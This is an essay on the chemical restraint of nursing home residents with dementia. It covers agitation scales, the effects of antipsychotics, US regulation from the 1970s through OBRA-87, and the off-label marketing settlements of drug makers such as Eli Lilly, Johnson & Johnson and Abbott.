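# Chemical restraint of people with dementia in nursing homes, a precedent for suppressing visible distress

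## Agitation in dementia, antipsychotic drugs and what counts as chemical restraint

Chemical restraint is the use of a drug to control a person's behavior rather than to treat an illness. In nursing homes it mostly affects residents with dementia, the loss of memory, reasoning and eventually speech caused by Alzheimer's disease and related brain diseases. For decades homes gave many of these residents antipsychotics, which are sedating drugs developed to treat schizophrenia and other psychoses. They include haloperidol and newer drugs such as risperidone, olanzapine and quetiapine. Most of this prescribing was off-label, meaning that doctors lawfully prescribed the drugs for a use the regulator had not approved. The usual reason was agitation. The drugs often made agitated residents quieter, but it is hard for an observer to tell whether they also made them better off.

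### What agitation is and how common it is

Agitation means restless, vocal or aggressive behavior, such as pacing, rocking, shouting, swearing, hitting, repeatedly calling for help, or shoving away an aide who is trying to help with a bath. Definitions differ, and the differences affect who gets treated. Cohen-Mansfield (1991), in *Instruction Manual for the Cohen-Mansfield Agitation Inventory (CMAI)*, defined it as inappropriate verbal, vocal or motor activity that an outside observer does not judge to "result directly from the needs or confusion" of the person. Under this definition, a man who shouts because he needs the toilet counts as agitated only if the observer doesn't recognize the reason.

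The International Psychogeriatric Association, a professional body for the mental health of older people, later surveyed its members and convened experts to try to agree on a definition of agitation. *Agitation in cognitive disorders* (Cummings, Mintzer and colleagues, 2014) sets out the resulting definition, which covers people with cognitive impairment who show excessive movement, verbal aggression or physical aggression. The behavior must persist or recur for at least two weeks, disable the person beyond what the dementia itself does, and be consistent with emotional distress. It must not come solely from another illness or from a poor care environment. The experts included the distress requirement partly so that doctors would not treat patients whose behavior upset only the people around them. But they also accepted that nobody can observe an emotional state directly, so clinicians have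 to infer distress from the same behavior they are deciding whether to treat.

Estimates of how common agitation is vary with the definition. *Agitation and mortality in dementia* (Ismail, Hosseinpour and colleagues, 2025) puts the published range at 5 to 88 percent of people with dementia. For those in residential facilities, *Individualised Music Playlist Based on the Iso‐Principle for De‐Escalating Agitation* gives a narrower range of 56 to 75 percent. In a large English study, *Healthcare resource utilisation and costs of agitation in people with dementia* (Panca, Livingston and colleagues, 2019), 40 percent of 1,424 care home residents with dementia scored above the usual threshold for clinically significant agitation. Severe agitation is much rarer, and the violent cases that come to mind most easily in arguments about medication are a small part of the total. *Relationship between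 the severity of agitation and quality of life in residents* cites a figure of 6.3 percent for severe agitation in German homes.

### Unmet need and brain disease

Cohen-Mansfield is the best-known proponent of the view that agitation expresses a need the person can no longer name. As *Digital biomarkers for early agitation detection in dementia* summarizes her model, dementia erodes people's ability to tell others what they need and to meet those needs themselves. In the ethnographic study *Agitation near the end of life with dementia*, care staff who took a similar view suggested pain, thirst, constipation, boredom, fear, noise and missing home as causes. One of them said that "the person will not shout for just no reason." The British psychologist Tom Kitwood put more weight on other people, and on the harm carers do when they deal badly with a person who has dementia.

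Cohen-Mansfield's earlier definition of agitation excludes behavior that an observer can trace to a need. Her later model fits this definition better than it first appears to, because it implies that much of the remaining behavior also comes from needs, but ones that no observer has recognized.

On the other account, agitation is a direct product of the disease. Cummings and colleagues note that clinical and brain-imaging studies both implicate the frontal lobes, which help to control impulses. *The course of neuropsychiatric symptoms in nursing home residents*, which followed residents for 30 months from admission, found that more severe dementia went with higher agitation scores throughout. If this account is right, a resident who shouts may sometimes have no unmet need for staff to discover, because the shouting would have a neurological cause, as a tremor does.

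In the English data that Panca and colleagues report, 13 percent of residents with very mild dementia were above the threshold for agitation, compared with 33 percent of those with mild dementia and 45 percent of those with either moderate or severe dementia. *How do care home staff understand, manage and respond to agitation* had found the same leveling off and concluded that worsening brain disease cannot fully explain agitation. That seems right, but it does little to decide between the disease account and the needs account. The needs account also predicts a rise with severity, since people lose speech as they get worse. And a defender of the disease account can reply that agitation depends on which part of the brain is damaged as well as how far the damage has gone.

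Both accounts can be true of the same person. *Environmental Triggers of Specific Subtypes of Agitation in People With Dementia* describes a third model that more or less combines them. In this model, behavioral symptoms appear when the demands on a person exceed a stress threshold, which dementia progressively lowers. A noisy dining room or a sore hip can then be enough to cause symptoms. A home can help by removing the trigger, even though it can do nothing about the disease.

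Agitation can still be suffering in its own right, whatever its source. In the English homes, staff and family both rated quality of life lower for residents with more agitation, and *Carer coping and resident agitation as predictors of quality of life* found that the link held over time. This is a fair starting point for defending drug treatment. A woman who screams for hours every day is probably in great distress, and it is not obviously kind to leave her that way because no one can find the cause.

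### What antipsychotics do

Antipsychotics block receptors for dopamine, a chemical messenger that nerve cells use in circuits for movement, motivation and attention. In psychosis, this reduces delusions and hallucinations, which some people with dementia also have. It also weakens the drive to act. Many of the drugs cause drowsiness because they block histamine receptors, as older allergy pills do. Antipsychotics also raise the risk of death in people with dementia, so the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires their labels to carry a boxed warning, its most serious kind.

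The drugs disturb movement because dopamine helps to control it. *Aripiprazole- and Lurasidone-Induced Akathisia* gives the typical order: muscle spasms within hours or days of starting, inner restlessness within days or weeks, stiffness and tremor within weeks or months, and sometimes, after months or years, involuntary movements that may never go away. The stiffness resembles Parkinson's disease. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that pays for and regulates American nursing homes, describes the signs for inspectors in *Revisions to State Operations Manual (SOM), Appendix PP* (2025), including slow movement, rigid muscles, a shuffling walk and an expressionless face. The loss of expression matters more here than in most patients, because the face is one of the few places where an observer can look for distress in somebody who no longer speaks.

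The inner restlessness is called akathisia. People with akathisia feel driven to move, and they pace, rock and fidget. *Overview of Movement Disorders Secondary to Drugs* calls it potentially very distressing. *Schizophrenia and disordered sensorimotor control* gives estimates of its frequency among people taking antipsychotics that range from 8 to 76 percent, though these are not specific to dementia. The same review notes that doctors often attribute akathisia to dopamine blockade, and that it can also follow rapid withdrawal of the drug.

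Cummings and colleagues' list of agitated behaviors also includes pacing, rocking and restlessness. Akathisia differs from agitation chiefly in how it feels, which a person with advanced dementia may be unable to report. A doctor who mistakes it for agitation could raise the dose of the drug that caused it. It is hard to know how often this happens in nursing homes. Both the English study and the 30-month study found more agitation among residents on antipsychotics. The most likely reason is that doctors prescribe the drugs to the most agitated residents, but restlessness caused by the drugs would produce the same result.

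### How caregivers score agitation

Research on agitation relies heavily on two scales. One of them, the Cohen-Mansfield Agitation Inventory, lists 29 behaviors, including hitting, biting, pacing, screaming and constant unwarranted requests for attention. On the form, *Cohen-Mansfield Agitation Inventory (CMAI)* (2016), the rater marks how often each behavior occurred over the past two weeks, from 1 for never to 7 for several times an hour. Totals range from 29, for someone with none of these behaviors, to 203. Researchers usually treat a total above 45 as clinically significant.

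The Neuropsychiatric Inventory is broader, with 12 domains that include agitation and apathy. For each domain, the rater scores the symptom's frequency from 1 to 4 and its severity from 1 to 3, then multiplies the two. Domain scores range from 0 to 12 and the total from 0 to 144. A domain score of 4 or more usually counts as clinically significant.

In both cases a caregiver supplies the ratings, because many residents could not fill in a questionnaire or follow an interview. But the caregiver's work gets easier when the resident is quiet, and some of the wording reflects the caregiver's point of view. The opening question on agitation in the Neuropsychiatric Inventory, which *Heart rate variability and risk of agitation in Alzheimer’s disease* reproduces, is whether the patient resists help at times or is "hard to handle." Caregivers can also miss the causes of agitation. Panca and colleagues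 cite a study in which each additional point on the Cohen-Mansfield scale was associated with a 3 percent higher likelihood that caregivers would rate the patient as being in pain. Yet staff in the English homes did not consider that agitation might be a sign of pain.

### Four ways to become quiet

An agitation score falls when a resident becomes quiet, and that can happen in four ways.

1. Someone removes the cause: treats the infection, changes the wet sheet, turns off the television.
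2. Someone relieves the distress although the cause remains. An aide may sit with a frightened man who goes on believing that he is in the wrong house. A drug can work this way too, if it eases the fear itself.
3. A drug suppresses only the expression. The resident is still in pain or afraid but is too drowsy or too stiff to show it, and has lost the means of calling for help.
4. The drug adds a distress of its own, such as akathisia in someone whom it has also made too rigid to pace.

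In an invented case, a woman with severe dementia has an untreated arthritic hip. She calls out several times an hour, screams and shifts about during the day, and hits and grabs at the aides who turn her in bed. She shows none of the other 24 behaviors on the Cohen-Mansfield inventory, so each of those scores 1, and her total is 53. The table compares the possible effects of giving her a painkiller with those of giving her a sedating antipsychotic.

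| Behavior | Untreated | On a painkiller | On a sedating drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calling for attention or help | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Screaming | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| General restlessness | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Hitting | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Grabbing | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| The other 24 behaviors | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Total | 53 | 37 | 37 |

On either drug, her score drops 16 points, to well under the threshold of 45. With the painkiller, she is awake and her hip hurts less. The sedating drug makes her sleep through much of the day, but her hip hurts as much as before, so she still hits out when the aides move her. An attentive nurse might notice this in the score for hitting, but it would be hard to see from the total. The Neuropsychiatric Inventory might record her withdrawal as apathy, but only if someone looked beyond the agitation domain and the rater recognised sleepiness in an old woman as a new symptom. Trials of pain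 relief in real nursing homes have since tested whether cases like hers are common.

### The legal definition

In American law, the limit on chemical restraint depends on why the home gave the drug. Two sections of the federal nursing home rules, 42 CFR 483.10 and 483.12, give residents the right to be free from chemical restraints "imposed for purposes of discipline or convenience" and not required to treat their medical symptoms. When a restraint is justified, the home must use the least restrictive alternative for the least time and document that it keeps re-evaluating the need, according to eCFR's *Freedom from abuse, neglect, and exploitation*, the government's online text of section 483.12 as of June 2026.

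Under this wording, any drug at any dose can be a chemical restraint, depending on why it is given. A tablet is treatment if a doctor orders it for a resident whose hallucinations terrify her, but the same tablet is chemical restraint if the night staff give it to keep the corridor quiet and she has no symptom that requires it. A separate, blunter federal rule covers state veterans' homes. According to the text on FindLaw, it counts any "inappropriate use" of a sedating drug to control a resident's behavior as chemical restraint.

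Purpose is difficult to prove because inspectors rely on the chart, and staff can always record a reason there. CMS defines a medical symptom as an indication or characteristic of a medical, physical or psychological condition, and an entry that reads "agitation" easily fits that definition. Perhaps for this reason, the agency's guidance to inspectors now covers more than purpose. Its definition of "convenience" includes any unnecessary medication that subdues a resident or reduces the effort staff need to make, whether or not anyone intended that effect. If staff should have tried an approach without drugs first, and nothing in the resident's condition ruled it out, a drug that makes care easier counts as a restraint. In one of the agency's examples, a resident resists a bath and pinches an aide. Staff don't look into why, and before the next bath they subdue the resident with medication.

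The two readings lead to different conclusions about the woman with the bad hip. Under the wording of the regulation, a doctor who sincerely thought the sedating drug was treating a symptom of her dementia has not restrained her. Under the guidance, the home probably has restrained her, because nobody checked whether she was in pain and the drug made her less work to care for.

### Proxies and Goodhart's law

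When residents cannot describe how they feel, caregivers have little choice but to rely on a proxy, an observable sign that they track in place of what they care about. Quietness is one such proxy for contentment. Goodhart's law is that a proxy tends to become less reliable once people use it as a target, because there is often an easier way to change it than by improving what it stands for. The law is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who made the point about monetary policy in 1975. If no sedating drug is available, a resident who stops shouting quite likely feels better, but staff can infer much less from the silence when a drug alone could have caused it.

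The law applies to this history twice. Homes were guided by how quiet their residents were, although nobody published a score for it. CMS was later guided by a figure it did publish, the percentage of a home's long-stay residents (those there for more than 100 days) who receive an antipsychotic. That figure was itself a proxy for good care.

Chemical restraint in nursing homes is a precedent because people with power over residents who could not speak for themselves had an easy way to remove the signs of distress without removing the distress. Outsiders then tried to correct them by counting how often the drugs were used. This can happen without anyone meaning harm, because a nurse who gives a screaming resident a tablet and watches her fall asleep has helped, as far as she can see.

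## American nursing homes in the 1970s and the reform law of 1987

Chlorpromazine, the first antipsychotic, went on sale in the United States in 1954 as Thorazine. Its maker, Smith, Kline & French Laboratories, soon recommended it for much more than psychosis. The company's pamphlet for doctors, *In the Treatment of the Mental and Emotional Disturbances of Everyday Practice* (1956), covered its use in "senile agitation." An advertisement from about the same time advised doctors to carry ampuls in their bags to quickly control a belligerent old patient. The OSH Museum, which preserves the history of Oregon's state psychiatric hospital, quotes another text in which the company promised that Thorazine "calms anxious, agitated, protesting and rebellious patients" and leaves their memory and judgment intact.

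The number of nursing home beds more than tripled between 1960 and 1970, partly because Congress created Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance programs for old and poor Americans, in 1965. States were also emptying their mental hospitals and sent thousands of elderly patients to nursing homes. The number of elderly patients in the hospitals fell by more than a third between 1969 and 1973. Nursing homes had few nurses, and aides and orderlies, most of them untrained, gave 80 to 90 percent of the care. These figures come from the Senate Special Committee on Aging's *Drugs in Nursing Homes* (1975) and the summaries of companion papers printed with it.

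### The Senate inquiry

A subcommittee under Senator Frank Moss of Utah had held 22 hearings on long-term care since 1969. Moss asked federal auditors to find out how much nursing homes' drugs cost. Tranquilizers, a term that then covered antipsychotics as well as milder drugs such as Valium, made up about a fifth of an annual drug bill of $300 million. Two antipsychotics, Thorazine and Mellaril, accounted for $30 million, or about $30 for every nursing home resident in the country. The senators conceded that tranquilizers have many legitimate uses and that they could only infer misuse from the spending. They had no figure for how many residents took the drugs.

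The subcommittee relied mainly on people who worked in the homes for evidence of why staff gave residents sedating drugs. It based its hearings in Minnesota on more than 50 sworn statements. One aide described colleagues who woke residents to give them tranquilizers so that the residents would "stay out of their hair." A practical nurse swore that another nurse gave residents far more sedative than the doctor had ordered, took the extra from other residents' supplies, and wrote the ordered dose on the chart. If that happened often, studies based on charts and prescriptions from the period understate how much sedation some residents received.

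Payment rules could also reward sedation. Senator Charles Percy explained that Illinois paid homes according to a resident's disabilities, at $6 a month for each point. A "behavior problem" was worth 8 points, and the daily tranquilizer injections that went with it were worth another 6. Heavily tranquilized residents often developed bedsores, which added 8 more. A resident with all three earned the home an extra $132 a month, which the home would have lost if it got that person out of bed and off the drug. The average nursing home then charged about $600 a month.

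The industry disputed the accusations. A. B. Magnus Jr., who ran a home in Illinois, wrote in the trade association's magazine that they rested on hearsay. He argued that drugging residents would increase a home's costs and would require several licensed professions to conspire or keep quiet. He had a point about the hearsay, since much of the testimony came from letters by unhappy relatives, who are not a fair sample of families. But the argument about costs is weak in a state that paid extra for the results of sedation. Sedation also did not require a conspiracy, because a doctor could leave a standing order and seldom visit, and federal rules required a registered nurse only on the day shift. From January 1974, those rules also let unlicensed aides hand out medication after a state-approved course.

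The Senate Special Committee on Aging thought the drugs also went to the wrong people. It cited Elaine Brody and Morton Kleban, researchers at a geriatric center in Philadelphia, who had studied old people with mental impairments. Staff tended to regard the aggressive and bossy ones as difficult, but Brody and Kleban saw the same behavior as a drive toward self-improvement. The senators concluded that the residents most likely to be tranquilized might also have the best chance of rehabilitation. That is a hopeful reading of one study, but it suggests that the drugs may have deprived some residents of that chance.

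### A year of prescriptions in Tennessee

The first good figures on antipsychotic use came from Tennessee. In *A Study of Antipsychotic Drug Use in Nursing Homes* (1980), Ray, Federspiel and Schaffner used Medicaid payment records to trace prescriptions for 5,902 people who lived in 173 homes throughout 1976. About 43 percent received an antipsychotic that year. Residents of larger homes received more of the drugs, and doctors with more nursing home patients prescribed more for each one.

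The authors took this pattern as a sign of misuse. If doctors were prescribing only to treat illness, the amount a patient received should not depend on how many other patients the doctor had. It might well do so if busy doctors had little time to examine patients and prescribed what the staff asked for.

But a possible innocent explanation is that large homes took in more people with serious mental illness, including those leaving the state hospitals, so the doctors who served these homes had both bigger practices and sicker patients. The study could not rule this out because payment records contain little about how residents behaved. Later research also gives little support to the finding about large homes. Cioltan, Alshehri and colleagues (2017), in *Variation in use of antipsychotic medications in nursing homes*, reviewed 19 American studies published from 2000 to 2015, and the ones that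 found a link with size mostly found more prescribing in smaller homes. Four of the studies linked heavier use to fewer registered nurses. A shortage of nurses probably explains heavy use better than the size of the home does.

The 43 percent figure includes anyone who received the drug at any time in the year, so the share on a given day would have been lower. A later study by Mark Beers and colleagues, described in the Los Angeles Times' *Study Warns of Drugging in Nursing Homes*, examined one month of records for 850 residents of 12 Massachusetts homes. About a quarter were on antipsychotics.

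### How the 1987 law worked

The government had already tried a milder remedy. From 1974, Medicare and Medicaid required a pharmacist to review each resident's drugs every month and report problems to the home's administrator and medical director. *Reviews of Medicaid Financed Drug Therapy in Nursing Homes*, a report by congressional auditors at the GAO, found that at many homes the reviewing pharmacist also filled the prescriptions, so reporting a problem could mean criticizing his own sales and annoying a customer. The auditors also found that the government had given reviewers too little guidance.

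In *Improving the Quality of Care in Nursing Homes* (1986), the Institute of Medicine, which advises the government on health, attributed the problem partly to staffing and warned that homes with too few nurses might be using antipsychotics to compensate. Congress responded the next year with the Nursing Home Reform Act, part of a budget law known as OBRA-87. The act's rules on antipsychotics took effect in October 1990, and the Senate Special Committee on Aging held a forum on chemical restraint in 1991.

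Take a home that wants to give haloperidol to a man with dementia who hits the aides. Gurwitz, Bonner and Berwick (2017), in *Reducing Excessive Use of Antipsychotic Agents in Nursing Homes*, describe most of what the rules asked of it:

1. The doctor needs an accepted reason. A psychosis would do, and so would dementia with behavior that endangers the man or other people. Restlessness, wandering, insomnia or a failure to cooperate would not be enough alone.
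2. Staff have to document the problem in numbers, for example by counting how often he hits someone.
3. They have to try something other than a drug, such as activities chosen for him in case he is bored or lonely.
4. If he does go on the drug, the home has to attempt a gradual dose reduction after six months.

The monthly pharmacist's review continued, and the law added a yearly review of drugs that act on the mind. State inspectors visited homes and could cite those that broke the rules. Crystal, Jarrín and colleagues (2020) explain in *National Partnership to Improve Dementia Care in Nursing Homes Campaign* that the same law led to the resident assessment, the standard form on which each home reports its residents' condition and treatment to the government.

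Before the law, a family or an inspector who suspected chemical restraint had to show that a prescription was improper. The law instead required the home to show that it was justified. The dose reduction was probably the cleverest part, because it tested whether each resident still needed as much of the drug. A resident who hit people no more often on half the dose probably did not need the full one. Such tests matter in dementia because agitation can fade as the disease advances, so a prescription can easily outlast the behavior that prompted it.

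Still, a nurse who wanted the drug to continue could record more hitting, or report that activities had failed after a half-hearted attempt. The Center for Medicare Advocacy, a legal group that represents patients, later told the Senate that the government had enforced the rules weakly.

### What happened to prescribing

Antipsychotic use fell at first. Shorr, Fought and Ray (1994) followed 9,432 Tennessee Medicaid enrollees aged 65 or over from April 1989 to September 1991, before and after the rules took effect. Use dropped from 23.9 to 17.5 days per 100 days in a nursing home, a decline of about 27 percent. Fewer residents started the drugs, and fewer took them long-term. Doctors did not make up the difference by prescribing more of other psychotropic drugs.

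Other studies from the early 1990s found declines of up to 36 percent (Rovner and colleagues, 1992). Garrard and colleagues (1995) also found a decline in Minnesota.

None of these comparisons had a control group of homes exempt from the law, because it applied to almost the whole country at once. Antipsychotic use might already have been falling after years of hearings and bad publicity. Homes had also known since 1987 that the rules were coming, and any that cut back early would make the law's effect look smaller than it was. *A ten-year review of the effect of OBRA-87 on psychotropic prescribing practices* provides some evidence against an earlier decline. It used pharmacy records from a 514-bed teaching home, where the share of residents on antipsychotics had been stable from 1984 until the rules began. This was only one home, however, and a medical school's home may not be typical.

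The Tennessee results also varied widely between homes. Antipsychotic use fell by 41 percent in homes where both earlier use and night staffing were above the median, and rose by 2 percent where both were below it. Part of this gap would be expected by chance, since homes with unusually high use tend to move back toward the average. But night staffing also mattered, because a single aide with forty residents cannot sit with a man who won't stay in bed.

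A small experiment gives a better idea of what the law could do by itself. *Reducing Antipsychotic Drug Use in Nursing Homes* compared two rural Tennessee homes with two similar homes. In the first two only, researchers taught doctors, nurses and aides to manage behavior without drugs and encouraged gradual withdrawal of antipsychotics. The program began in August 1990, two months before the new rules, so all four homes were soon under the same law. Both pairs started at 29 days of antipsychotic use per 100 days of residence. Use fell by 13 percent, to about 25 days, in the comparison homes and by 72 percent, to about 8 days, in the homes with training.

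Behavior problems did not become more frequent in either pair, even among the 48 percent of users in the trained homes who came off the drugs for at least three months. The researchers had not assigned the homes at random, and they had picked homes with high use, which presumably had more needless prescribing to remove. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that only the drugs kept these residents calm. Many of them had been exposed to the risks of an antipsychotic that did little or nothing even to keep them quiet.

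The studies of the law's effects mostly counted drugs, so they could not show whether residents felt better.

### The newer drugs

By 1995, according to Gurwitz and colleagues, only 16 percent of nursing home residents were on antipsychotics. Use then began to rise again, although the law remained in force. Risperidone had reached the American market in 1994, and olanzapine and quetiapine followed within three years. These drugs, called atypical antipsychotics, tend to cause less stiffness and tremor than haloperidol, especially at low doses, and their makers promoted them as much safer. Within five years of their introduction, they had almost entirely replaced the older drugs in nursing homes.

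The belief that the newer antipsychotics were safer probably weakened the law in practice. Much of the worry about the older drugs had concerned visible damage, such as a shuffling walk or involuntary tongue movements. A doctor who switched a resident to risperidone could feel that he had dealt with the problem, and he had less reason to ask whether she needed an antipsychotic at all. The rules allowed him to prescribe it for dangerous agitation if the chart supported the prescription. The FDA did not warn until 2005 that the newer drugs raised the risk of death in people with dementia.

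Regulators and researchers were slow to measure the change. The HHS Office of Inspector General, the federal health department's internal auditor, reported that use of psychotropic drugs in nursing homes had been rising since 1995, but that category includes antidepressants and sleeping pills. Liperoti and colleagues (2003) could still find no data on how antipsychotic use in nursing homes was split between newer and older drugs.

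The extra prescribing also didn't bring much visible improvement. The Commonwealth Fund's *The Quality of Antipsychotic Drug Prescribing in Nursing Homes* (2005), a summary of research by Briesacher and colleagues, reports that behavior improved in 6 percent of treated residents and worsened in 12 percent. The study had no untreated group, and dementia gets worse anyway, so some of these residents might have done even worse without the drug. But a doctor seeing such results should at least have tried lowering the dose.

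Crystal and colleagues report that the share of long-stay residents on antipsychotics had reached 23.9 percent by the end of 2011, a figure that excludes people with schizophrenia and two other diagnoses. Before the rules began, Shorr, Fought and Ray had found that residents in Tennessee were on the drugs for 23.9 days in every 100, which means that about 24 percent were on them on an average day. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the Tennessee figure covers one state and counts days, while the 2011 figure is national and counts residents who received the drug in the week before an assessment. On this rough comparison, the decline that followed the law had disappeared by the time the government began its campaign against the drugs in 2012.

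## How drug companies sold sedation to nursing homes

While antipsychotic use was climbing again in the late 1990s, drug companies built sales forces to call on nursing homes. Much of what the public knows about their methods comes from four federal cases that ended in settlements between 2009 and 2013. Three involved drug makers (Eli Lilly, Johnson & Johnson and Abbott Laboratories), and the fourth involved Omnicare, a pharmacy company that supplied nursing homes and advised on which drugs their residents should take.

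A doctor may prescribe a drug off-label, but its maker may not promote it for a use the FDA has not approved. Doing so is misbranding, because the label cannot give proper directions for a use the FDA has never found safe and effective. Lilly, Abbott and a Johnson & Johnson subsidiary each pleaded guilty to misdemeanor misbranding, which does not require proof of intent to deceive. They also paid to settle civil claims. A guilty plea is good evidence for the facts a company admits, but companies negotiate those facts and try to keep them narrow. Some of the best-known details come from charges and complaints that never went to trial.

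### Eli Lilly and olanzapine

The FDA approved olanzapine, which Lilly sells as Zyprexa, for psychotic disorders in September 1996. Six weeks later, the agency warned Lilly that its marketing for elderly patients was misleading, and objected that a company officer had described weight gain as a benefit. Lilly at first sold the drug mainly to psychiatrists. By 1999 it was about to lose its patent on the antidepressant Prozac, its biggest product, and it formed a sales force for nursing homes. The force grew from 15 people in 1999 to 160 by early 2000, according to the Justice Department's *Government's Memorandum for Entry of Plea and Sentencing*, filed in January 2009.

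Few people in nursing homes had schizophrenia, but most had dementia, so Lilly's representatives promoted Zyprexa by talking about symptoms and avoiding diagnoses. Their brochure featured an invented resident, Rose Jackson, who was agitated and aggressive and thought people were poisoning her food. Neither the brochure nor the guide to using it gave her a diagnosis. Lilly suggested that representatives describe Rose to doctors as a patient who needed "extra nursing time." They were to tell doctors that such patients would need less nursing time on Zyprexa, and that nurses would call the doctor less often.

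The slogan "5 at 5" meant 5 milligrams at 5 p.m. Sales representatives allegedly told doctors and other health workers that this dose would help with sleep problems, behavior and dementia, and that the sleepiness it caused was a benefit rather than a side effect. A resident who took the drug at 5 p.m. would probably be drowsy through the evening and into the night, when homes have the fewest staff. That would likely appeal to an aide working alone, whether or not the resident had been sleeping badly.

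Lilly representatives opened their sales calls with a reprint of a six-week trial by company researchers, in which low doses of olanzapine reduced agitation and psychosis more than a placebo did in 206 nursing home residents with Alzheimer's disease. Two other Lilly trials, from 1995 and 2001, found the drug no better than placebo in Alzheimer's patients. Lilly had the 1995 result before the sales calls began, though the 2001 result came after the first calls. Prosecutors found no evidence that representatives showed doctors either trial.

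A second reprint was officially "non-promotional," so representatives could discuss it only in response to unsolicited questions. Managers got around this by suggesting that representatives ask doctors if they had questions about the study.

In January 2009 Lilly agreed to plead guilty and to pay $615 million in criminal penalties and up to $800 million in civil ones. Former Lilly sales representatives had brought all four civil lawsuits, according to the Department of Justice's *Eli Lilly and Company Agrees to Pay $1.415 Billion to Resolve Allegations*. Lilly admitted that it had promoted Zyprexa as a treatment for dementia in elderly people between September 1999 and March 2001. "5 at 5" was part of the charge but not of the facts Lilly admitted. The argument about nursing time comes from evidence that prosecutors said they would present at trial.

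Prosecutors also maintained that the promotion went on until at least November 2003, and they had some good evidence for that date. That month, after newspapers ran stories about off-label prescribing, a Lilly manager left a voicemail warning staff against using "the old Martha, which is totally off-label." Martha was an invented patient with dementia whom Lilly had used to sell Zyprexa to family doctors. Lilly never admitted that it continued the promotion that long, and its public statement, as IndustryWeek reported it, kept to the dates in the plea.

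### Johnson & Johnson, Omnicare and the consultant pharmacists

Johnson & Johnson's subsidiary Janssen sold risperidone as Risperdal. In 2013 Janssen admitted that from March 3, 2002 until the end of 2003 it had promoted the drug for psychotic symptoms "and associated disturbances" in elderly people who had dementia but not schizophrenia. That period starts on the day the FDA narrowed the drug's approved use from psychotic disorders in general to schizophrenia alone. Before then, Janssen could have argued that the label covered hallucinations in dementia.

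The government's civil complaint covered a longer period, 1999 to 2005, and made more serious allegations. The Department of Justice's *Johnson & Johnson To Pay More Than $2.2 Billion To Resolve Fraud* describes an "ElderCare" sales force that kept promoting Risperdal for behavior in dementia despite FDA warnings. It also alleges that a company study found a significant risk of stroke in elderly patients with dementia, and that Janssen then pooled the data with other studies, making the overall risk look lower. Pooling is a normal way to get a more reliable estimate, but it would be misleading if the added studies covered people at lower risk, or if Janssen used the pooled figure to hide a danger it had already found. No court decided whether Janssen had misused the data in this way.

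Omnicare was the largest pharmacy company serving nursing homes, and its hundreds of consultant pharmacists read residents' charts and recommended drugs to their doctors. In January 2010 the Department of Justice accused Johnson & Johnson of paying Omnicare kickbacks to buy and recommend Johnson & Johnson drugs. The allegations concerned pharmacists' monthly reviews of residents' drugs, in which congressional auditors had already found conflicts of interest.

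The main arrangement, according to the complaint, was that Johnson & Johnson paid Omnicare increasing rebates as long as Omnicare ran "Active Intervention Programs," in which its pharmacists urged doctors to prescribe Johnson & Johnson drugs. Doctors accepted the pharmacists' recommendations more than 80 percent of the time. The Department of Justice alleged that Johnson & Johnson knew this and regarded the pharmacists as an "extension" of its own sales force. Johnson & Johnson also paid Omnicare for data and gave it grants and educational funding, all of which the government said were disguised kickbacks. Eric Holder, then the attorney general, later said the pharmacists were supposed to be independent gatekeepers.

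Omnicare had already settled in November 2009, paying $98 million to resolve several matters, including its civil liability for taking the alleged kickbacks. Johnson & Johnson fought the case at first. It argued that the payments were ordinary rebates for market share and that federal law allowed them, according to Scrip's *J&J seeks dismissal of US case claiming kickbacks to Omnicare*.

Johnson & Johnson settled in 2013 for $2.2 billion. Its subsidiary Janssen agreed to pay $400 million in criminal penalties, and $149 million of the total went to the Omnicare claims, according to Senior Housing News' *Johnson & Johnson to Pay $2.2 Billion Settlement Tied to Nursing Home Kickbacks* (2013). Much of the rest had little to do with nursing homes, since the settlement also covered marketing for use in children and the marketing of two other drugs. Johnson & Johnson said that Janssen accepted accountability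 for the conduct in its guilty plea. Janssen denied the civil allegations, according to Bloomberg.

Omnicare had a conflict of interest, because its pharmacists advised doctors on whether residents needed a drug at all. If a resident came off Risperdal, Omnicare lost a sale and perhaps part of its rebate. The argument that these were ordinary rebates has some force, since large buyers in most industries get volume discounts, but the conflict existed even if every payment was legal.

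### Abbott and valproate

The evidence is firmest for Abbott because the company signed a detailed account of its conduct, the Department of Justice's *Agreed Statement of Facts* (2012). Abbott sold valproate as Depakote for epilepsy, the manic phase of bipolar disorder and migraine prevention. Valproate can make people sleepy, though it is not an antipsychotic. In early 1998 Abbott set up a nursing home sales force, largely to sell Depakote for agitation in dementia.

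Abbott admitted that it trained sales representatives to tell nursing homes that they could avoid the work and cost of complying with the 1987 reform law by using Depakote, its brand of valproate. Until December 2006, the federal guidelines under that law had specific restrictions for antipsychotics but none for valproate. Switching a resident from an antipsychotic to Depakote benefited only the home, and the resident lost the protection of the required dose reductions.

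Abbott's own trials gave it little reason to think valproate worked. The largest compared the drug with placebo in 172 nursing home residents with dementia and symptoms resembling mania. Abbott suspended the trial in March 1999 because residents on valproate had too many side effects, especially sleepiness. About half of the residents who became sleepy also ate less and lost weight. The drug had no effect on the signs of mania it was supposed to treat, and the Cohen-Mansfield inventory of agitated behaviors was the only scale that showed an improvement.

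Abbott's report on the trial concluded that this improvement was independent of sleepiness. But two years later, one of the company's associate medical directors wrote that for many of the patients "somnolence was the true 'treatment' effect." The inventory alone cannot show whether he was right, because sleepiness also lowers the score. The improvement also tended to appear at the highest dose, where side effects were more common.

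Abbott started another trial in 2000 and stopped it after enrolling 121 of a planned 390 patients. Abbott Laboratories' *Depakote in agitation assoc with dementia (LTC)* (2003), an internal summary, reports that the placebo group did better than both groups on valproate, and significantly better than the lower-dose group. With so few patients, this was weak evidence that the drug was useless. The summary suggests that staff had paid the patients more attention because of the earlier safety problems, and that this may have helped the placebo group. This was only a guess at the reason for a disappointing result, but it implied that attention could calm people with dementia. Abbott reported the trial to the FDA but never published it in a medical journal.

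A third trial, largely funded by the federal government, tested valproate in 153 nursing home residents and found no benefit over placebo. Abbott heard the preliminary results in May 2003 but kept giving its sales representatives reprints about a 56-patient study in which 68 percent of patients on valproate had become less agitated, compared with 52 percent on placebo. That difference fell just short of statistical significance, and the researchers had called for a larger trial. Abbott did not give its sales force the negative study until February 2006, and it marked the reprint for their education only, which meant they could not show it to doctors.

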